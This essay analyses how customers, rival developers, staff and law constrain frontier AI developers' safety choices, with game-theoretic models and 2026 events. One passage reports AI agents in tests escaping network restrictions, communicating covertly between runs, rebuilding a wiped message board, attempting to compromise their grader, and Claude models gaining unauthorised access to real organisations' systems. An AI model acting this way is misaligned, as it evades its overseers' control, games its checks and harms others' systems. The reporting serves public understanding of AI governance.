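A second party can change the result without contacting the customer. Suppose the developer's safety researchers say they will resign if it shortens the tests. Their departure would cost 30, and the developer thinks they would actually leave with probability q. Giving in to the customer now has an expected cost of 10 + 30q. If the developer can't recover any of the loss and p is 0.5, refusing still costs 20, so the developer should refuse whenever q is above one third. But if the customer is certain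 to leave, refusing costs 40, and giving in costs as much only if the researchers are certain to resign.

All these figures are costs to the developer. If shorter tests also exposed the public to expected harm worth 100, the threshold would not change unless someone could make the developer bear part of it.

### Do the parties who reward speed have a veto?

A pessimist about AI safety could use dependence theory to argue as follows:

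1. Safety work costs speed.
2. Developers depend on parties who reward speed.
3. Those parties can withhold what they supply.
4. Therefore, those parties hold a veto over safety.

The first premise is largely true, as OpenAI's delays and monitoring costs with Astra showed. But there are exceptions. For example, training a model not to cheat on its tasks can also make it a better product.

The second premise is true but leaves a lot out. Customers and investors often want the next model soon, but developers also depend on safety researchers and government officials, some of whom will push for a later release.

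Whether the third premise holds depends on how much discretion the stakeholder has. A customer with a year left on a fixed contract may not be free to cancel, and an investor can't take back money the developer has already spent. Declining to renew or to invest again is still a real power, but they may not be able to use it before the release in question.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the power to withhold money isn't a veto. A decision can't change without a veto holder's agreement, but a developer that only stands to lose money can choose to accept the loss. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and stayed in business, so the people who wanted that model sooner evidently had no veto over the delay. Withholding comes close to a veto only if the loss would ruin the developer, the developer couldn't replace what it lost in time, and nobody else could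 impose a comparable loss on it for giving in.

Another objection is that many threats lack credibility because withdrawal hurts the party that withdraws. This applies to customers who are bargaining, but not to those who switch to a rival because its model is newer and better. They gain by leaving and don't have to threaten anyone. Managers who expect to lose such customers may shorten the tests without receiving any demands.

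Safety also attracts some staff and customers. A researcher may choose an employer for its safety work, and a bank may pay more for a model it trusts with its accounts, so testing can earn back part of what it costs. But these people can't easily check what they are rewarding, which Pfeffer and Salancik recognised as a general problem for anyone who makes demands of an organisation. Customers can see when a model comes out and try it the same day, but they usually can't see how long the evaluators had to test it. A developer will therefore lose some of the customers who wanted speed if it releases late, but may well keep those who wanted safety if it cuts its tests.

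## Rival developers and promises that depend on each other

If every frontier developer spent an extra six weeks testing its next model, impatient customers would have no faster developer to switch to, and each company would lose very little business. If one rival refused to do the same, the others would lose business to it. That rival can put pressure on the other developers without having a vote on their decisions, signing a contract with them or making a threat.

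A rival can also make a safeguard less useful without taking any customers. Suppose a developer spends heavily on filters that stop its model from helping anyone make a virus more contagious. If a rival releases an equally capable model without such filters, an attacker can use that one. The first developer's filters still stop people who don't think to look elsewhere, but they prevent much less harm.

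OpenAI and Anthropic both account for rivals in their safety frameworks. OpenAI is concerned about safeguards losing their value, while Anthropic also worries about falling behind.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its provision in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical capability system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

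The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but never requires it to, so a rival has no veto. A rival can still lower the minimum, because "more protective than the other developer" could mean only slightly more protective than a very careless one. The condition about overall risk seems stricter, but it may become easier to meet as the rival's release does more damage, since OpenAI's own contribution then looks small beside it.

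OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to that judgement, so a rival's release could plausibly influence it without OpenAI acknowledging this publicly.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon after OpenAI published it. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. If that's right, the provision about rivals may matter less than it appears, because a company with so much discretion has little need for an exception.

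### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter as written. According to GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

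The company called this a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*.

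In its announcement, Anthropic blamed rivals, but also a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that the strictest protections might be beyond any single company, a problem that better behaviour by OpenAI or Google would not solve. It gave the example of a security standard that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

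An appendix that Anthropic kept in its July 2026 version sets out how the company will respond to competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. If one competitor merely adopts a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

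The appendix leaves out what is probably the most likely case, in which several developers are roughly level and at least one is careless. Anthropic could still choose to delay in that case, but it hasn't promised to. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, dismisses that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The same objection applies to the commitment to match careful competitors, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

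The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently, and OpenAI's older clause is the more cautious on this point. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it lowers its safeguards, so they stay up if it can't tell. Anthropic needs strong evidence about its competitors before these commitments oblige it to delay, so it may carry on when it is unsure. It expects that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

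### When trust is enough

A simple game shows why a developer might race even if it would prefer that nobody did. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice.

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both slow down. Racing alone wins customers but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the racing developer too, so it is worth only 3. A developer that slows down alone loses its customers and still faces the risk from its rival.

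Let p be the probability that the other developer slows. Slowing is then worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Slowing is the better choice when

4p > 2 + p

which means when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, slowing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so a developer that prefers mutual caution, and thinks its rival as likely as not to slow, should still race. If both reason this way, they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4.

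More rivals make this harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each slows independently with probability 0.9, and one racing is enough to spoil the result for everyone who slows. The chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is just under the threshold, so the developer could consider each rival 90% reliable and still have reason to race.

This result is fragile, because slowing would come out slightly ahead if it were worth even 0.2 rather than 0 when exactly one of the four raced. The assumption that the four decide independently matters more. If a new law made them act together, each would still slow with probability 0.9, but the probability that all four slow would rise from 0.66 to 0.9. A common rule can therefore help even if it doesn't make any individual rival more reliable.

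The problem is much worse if racing alone gives 5 instead of 3, because the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whether the other developer slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so even complete trust is no reason to slow. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing. With a penalty between 1 and 2, trust would matter again, because slowing would be better only if the other developer also slowed. With a penalty above 2, slowing would be better whatever the other developer did.

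Which game describes frontier AI depends mostly on how much a company would gain by getting ahead and how badly its own haste could hurt it. People who believe the first company to build a superhuman system will dominate the world economy tend to see a prisoner's dilemma. Those who expect such a system to escape its builder's control see something closer to the first game, because the winning company would be harmed too.

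### The incident and the September statements

The breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a small example of the second possibility. It began in OpenAI's own training and cybersecurity tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), summarising the findings of a UN-mandated scientific panel, reports that between May and July, AI agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until a July audit. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted the tests, the agents built another within days.

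According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. It then searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

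On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident suggested a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but not to stop training them. He said Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among developers in democratic countries and eventually between governments.

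The other leaders responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman agreed on behalf of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. Earlier that week, Altman had told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to The Irish Times.

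A developer playing the first game would say "alongside", but so would one that planned to race. A developer that races gets 3 in the first game if its rival slows and 2 if it doesn't, while in the prisoner's dilemma it gets 5 if its rival slows and 2 if it doesn't. In both games it wants its rival to slow, so it has a reason to announce that it will slow too. The statements should therefore have raised each company's estimate of p somewhat, but by less than the show of unity might suggest.

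### Those who didn't want to slow down

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the safety fears "made up". Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* pointed out that Nvidia profits from the industry's rapid growth. It also found that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were much less keen on a slowdown than closed developers. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were open-weight models from China, and most were cheaper than their leading Western competitors. Strict rules for frontier AI might keep such models out of Western markets, which gave their developers a commercial reason to be wary. Tom's Hardware said keeping them out might be partly the aim, but called this speculation.

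China's state-run Global Times made a similar accusation with less hesitation, describing the proposal as an attempt to contain China's development. The essay gave some support to this, since Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead while slowing down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* relates this to a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. In one outcome, both sides would like to pause but fear that the other won't, as in the first game above. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper argues that Amodei's essay assumes the second outcome and relies on export controls to hold China back. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as a greater loss, and restricting its chips doesn't achieve that.

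President Trump also rejected a slowdown, which made a government-backed agreement much less likely. Alberto quotes his reason, "whoever wins AI wins", in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anyone who believes that faces a prisoner's dilemma, so assurances from the other side won't change their choice.

### The antitrust obstacle

Even developers that trusted one another would take a legal risk by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a pact to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't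 wait for an exemption.

Within eight days of the essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development and using both remarks as evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. They argued that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable.

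According to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, the plaintiffs accepted that safety might require a pause, but called Amodei's plan a shortcut that replaces individual responsibility with collective limits. This is a sharp objection because antitrust law lets a company decide independently to slow down, but makes it risky for rivals to exchange the assurances that would raise p above 2/3. A statute that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, since developers would be obeying a law rather than colluding with each other.

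### What had happened by December

On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the chief executives of Google and Meta signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its measures as internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits the pace of development. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

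Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Release dates are weak evidence about the pace of development, because a developer may have trained a model months earlier. Still, nothing here suggests that the September statements delayed any developer's products for long.

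Anthropic then slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors for the first 14 days after training, though safety work is exempt. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

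UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, but that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety-related work and was moving more than 100 other employees. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible future limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, but not a matching delay.

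Neither game predicts this very well. In both, a developer that slows down alone gets 0, so one that expects a rival to race shouldn't slow down. The mismatch is partly because the games allow only two choices, while real developers can slow down a little. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company might lose six weeks and remain competitive, especially if it spends them on something it needs anyway, such as protecting its weights from theft.

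### Unable to act alone, or unwilling?

Rosenbacke and colleagues assume the leaders mean what they say. "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others," they write, and a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. There is some evidence that a cautious company can lose some of its lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

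Others suspect that this is a convenient excuse. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers. Both may be right about Anthropic's interests, but a developer can gain from a general slowdown and still be unable to bring one about. The steps it takes without its rivals are better evidence of its sincerity than whether it would gain.

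On that test, the claim that nobody can act alone is too strong. Anthropic postponed a training run without a promise from anyone else, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" also implies that a developer can benefit from going first, because good safety practices attract recruits and rivals then copy the practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

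The claim is much more plausible for a long pause. A developer that stopped for a year would probably fall behind its American rivals and might also lose its lead over Chinese ones, since Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A company can reasonably refuse to stop for a year unless others do, but that doesn't excuse failing to publish who has the authority to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing that information as a first step because it reveals nothing about capabilities and delays nothing.

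A unilateral delay would reassure rivals more if they could check it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But rivals can't measure the delay, since a data centre training the next frontier model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance.

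## Staff: leaving, threatening to leave and speaking up

Staff carry out a developer's safety work and often learn before anyone else when it is going badly. For example, the engineers who would have started Anthropic's training run know whether the company postponed it, but rivals can't see this. Staff who object to what they learn can resign, protest, or threaten to resign unless something changes.

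The economist Albert Hirschman set out a theory of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying what it sells, and voice means trying to change it. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway ran badly and didn't improve even though lorries were taking its freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries first. Public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers could tolerate losing these customers more easily than hearing their complaints.

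When staff can leave easily, an organisation can lose the people most likely to reform it. But managers have little reason to listen to people who plainly can't leave. Hirschman thought that voice, or speaking up, works best when members can leave but hesitate. He called the attachment that makes them hesitate loyalty, and argued that it gives them time to press for change while they can still threaten to leave.

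Safety teams at technology companies seem prone to the first problem. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a recurring pattern in which executives lose interest in such a team and gradually cut its funding, some members protest, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that safety is now everyone's job. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, both left. According to the blog post *openai exodus*, Leike said the company had starved the team of resources. Many more people heard the complaint because they left, but OpenAI lost two senior people who could have repeated it in meetings, and it dissolved the team within days.

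### Why researchers have leverage, and what limits it

Very few people can do the most advanced machine-learning research. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. When a researcher resigns, the developer loses their skills and a rival may gain them.

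Equity makes leaving more expensive. Employees' shares usually vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years, and anyone who resigns early gives up the rest. Curi notes that elite researchers get favourable vesting schedules, so this probably constrains ordinary engineers more. In its exit papers, OpenAI once threatened even the vested equity of people who wouldn't promise never to criticise the company. It dropped those terms in 2024 after Vox reported them. Shares also give the people who stay a financial interest in the company's growth. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to list on the stock market within a year.

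Confidentiality terms limit speaking up more than leaving, because a researcher can quit without revealing a secret but may not be able to show anyone why. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", which Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covered. In a passage that Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reproduces, they argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so.

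Replacement by AI systems may matter more than either in the long run. Each research task that a model takes over reduces the company's dependence on the people who used to do it. If models do nine tenths of a project, the few people who can do the remaining tenth might have more leverage for a while. But a threat to resign won't worry a manager who can assign the work to another thousand agents, so staff who want to use their leverage probably have limited time to do so.

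### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and it had the legal authority to replace the chief executive. Four of its six members made the decision: Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, who resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

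Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces text messages that later emerged in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. The messages show that Altman spent Sunday 19 November trying to negotiate his return. That evening Murati told him the directors had settled on another chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Altman asked whether "team" should send the board a letter. Murati replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Around midnight Altman suggested a petition in which everyone would say they were ready to quit and join a new venture.

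Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit there. During the night Murati asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft had positions for all OpenAI employees at the same pay, and he did. By early Monday nearly 500 people had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had helped to make the decision to dismiss Altman three days earlier. On the evening of 21 November, Murati reported an agreement that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

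The staff defeated OpenAI's board even though they had no formal say in who ran the company. The directors could legally have refused their demand, but almost nobody would have been left at the company. An ordinary protest would probably have failed. The letter succeeded because more than 90% of employees signed it, it made a specific demand, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant that employees would lose little by leaving.

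The staff do not deserve all the credit, though. Microsoft offered the jobs, and Altman and Murati, both executives, encouraged or helped to organise the petition. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. They also might not have moved to Microsoft together. On the Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support because rivals were already trying to recruit the technical team.

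People still dispute whether the dismissal was about safety. In one of the texts, Murati summarised the directors' wish as "Just not your hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that weekend that Sutskever had been at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security.

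The directors had most likely stopped trusting Altman, rather than objected to any particular model. But they were supposed to make sure that very powerful AI benefited humanity, so whether they could trust the person building it was partly a safety question. When the staff won, Toner and McCauley, two directors closely associated with concern about AI risk, lost their seats. The most effective staff revolt in the industry so far restored a chief executive, which is a reason for caution about expecting employees to restrain a developer.

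### Resignations and a petition in 2026

Two public resignations in February 2026 had much less effect. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it had been hard to make sure the organisation's values governed its actions, as Scripps News reported. Neither resignation seems to have changed company policy, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause later that month.

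In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

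Those endorsements are hard to count as concessions. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a petition puts little pressure on an executive who has signed it. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only days before the petition appeared. The signatories didn't threaten any action if the government refused, and they didn't fully agree with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one Google employee who signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

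Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had more visible consequences. Coxon had worked on pretraining, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), and had earlier worked at OpenAI. In his posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. About 100 million people saw them, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nolan (2026) argued in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this resignation differed from earlier ones because key people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low.

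Four days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The Irish Times reported that staff at several companies had been urging executives to pause development, so the resignation may well have influenced him. But he had other reasons, including the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own incidents, and he had signed a petition on the same theme in July. Coxon's resignation more plausibly affected the essay's timing than its proposals. Whatever influence it had came from publicity, since Anthropic could easily manage without one pretraining researcher. One colleague wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit made it easier for the others to use their voice.

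### A political donation and two state bills

In September Brockman abandoned a plan to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised the group. Brockman told staff in a message that it had "become so much of a distraction for people here" (The New York Times, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*). Lovely (2026) is headlined *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

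Brockman's explanation supports that, but staff weren't the only people complaining. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited a progressive campaign to make the group's money a political liability for candidates. Earlier in the year, an online campaign called QuitGPT urged users to cancel their subscriptions over Brockman's donations to a pro-Trump group, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

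The practical effect was also smaller than the sum suggests. Brockman and his wife had already given the first $25 million, and he said only that they had no plans to give more "at this time". Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that in October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. Staff may have changed what Brockman did with his money, but they did little to weaken the group he had funded.

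OpenAI's position on state regulation moved in the same direction. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped cause this shift. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, which is some evidence of their influence from someone who disliked it. OpenAI instead attributed its policy positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three explanations could be true, and the public evidence does not distinguish well between them. A record of what executives planned before the staff objected would help a great deal.

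### Three dismissals and another resignation

On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

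In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", and denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's newer, harder-to-monitor models. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable, and let safety researchers talk openly with people elsewhere. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

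Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. A company can have good legal reasons to keep such details private. Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier case looks similar. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he refused to sign the staff letter in 2023. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He says the company's stated reason was that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers, but that the real reason was a security memo he had sent to the board. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

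OpenAI told staff it "strongly agreed" with the fired researchers' recommendations, but Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The better test came in November, when OpenAI announced that it would admit four organisations, including METR. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, and it didn't. But Altman had promised outside access in September, so the letter may have changed nothing.

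The effect on the people who stayed is harder to observe but could be more important. Before October, a safety researcher at OpenAI might reasonably have thought that talking to METR was part of the job. Afterwards, that researcher had to guess where the limits were, which is why the letter included a request for clear rules. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who don't know the reasons may decide to say less.

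David Robinson had quit OpenAI shortly before. He had led transparency work on its safety team, and he argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism" for making things dangerous (Geo.tv, 2026, *OpenAI firings*). The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November are a step in the direction he wanted, but the Hugging Face breach would have given the company enough reason to add them even if Robinson had written nothing.

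### What the law protects

California gives AI safety staff some protection. Under Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

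The act leaves some large gaps:

- It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly for reports of suspected lawbreaking.
- It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, to the public or to a nonprofit such as METR. If the three researchers OpenAI fired had a claim under the act, it would have to rest on what they told executives or officials.
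- The danger has to be very large, on the same scale as the severe harm that OpenAI's own framework covers.

Staff outside California depend on other laws. Google DeepMind's London employees can use a 1998 British statute that protects certain disclosures about dangers to health or safety. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but it had not become law when California's act took effect. Even a strong law has limited value for a safety programme, because a researcher can use it to get compensation, or perhaps their job back, but probably not to regain the trust of colleagues who decide what to show them.

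### Should safety-minded staff leave?

A week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter to the researchers he had trained. He wrote that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. People inside a frontier developer face the same temptation, and a large salary adds to it.

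Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR and argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If so, a good researcher inside one company can't fix the main problem. Rai (2026) reported in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wanted the public to know about safety incidents, near misses and progress towards self-improving AI. An employee can't easily publish that information.

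People who leave can still speak out against the company. In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts asked two state attorneys general to block the company's restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Hirschman had already pointed out that nobody can fully exit from an organisation whose harms reach everyone, so leaving it tends to mean resigning in protest and fighting it from outside.

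The case for staying depends mainly on who would take the researcher's place. Suppose a safety researcher's work prevents 10 units of expected harm a year and a replacement's would prevent 7. Staying then prevents 3 units more than leaving. If the researcher could prevent 5 units at an outside evaluator, leaving is better by 2, unless their voice inside the company is worth more than that. But Bengio was addressing everyone who prioritises safety. If they all left and their replacements prevented only 1 unit each, each departure would lose 9 units and gain 5, so leaving would do harm overall unless losing so many people at once forced the company to slow down.

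The case for leaving is different for people who make models more capable. If a pretraining researcher's work adds to the risk, leaving helps even if the replacement is nearly as good. This is a weakness in Bengio's advice, which selects people by their values when their jobs matter at least as much. A developer might slow down slightly if its most worried pretraining researchers left, whereas losing its most worried safety researchers would leave it with the same product and fewer people to find the flaws in it.

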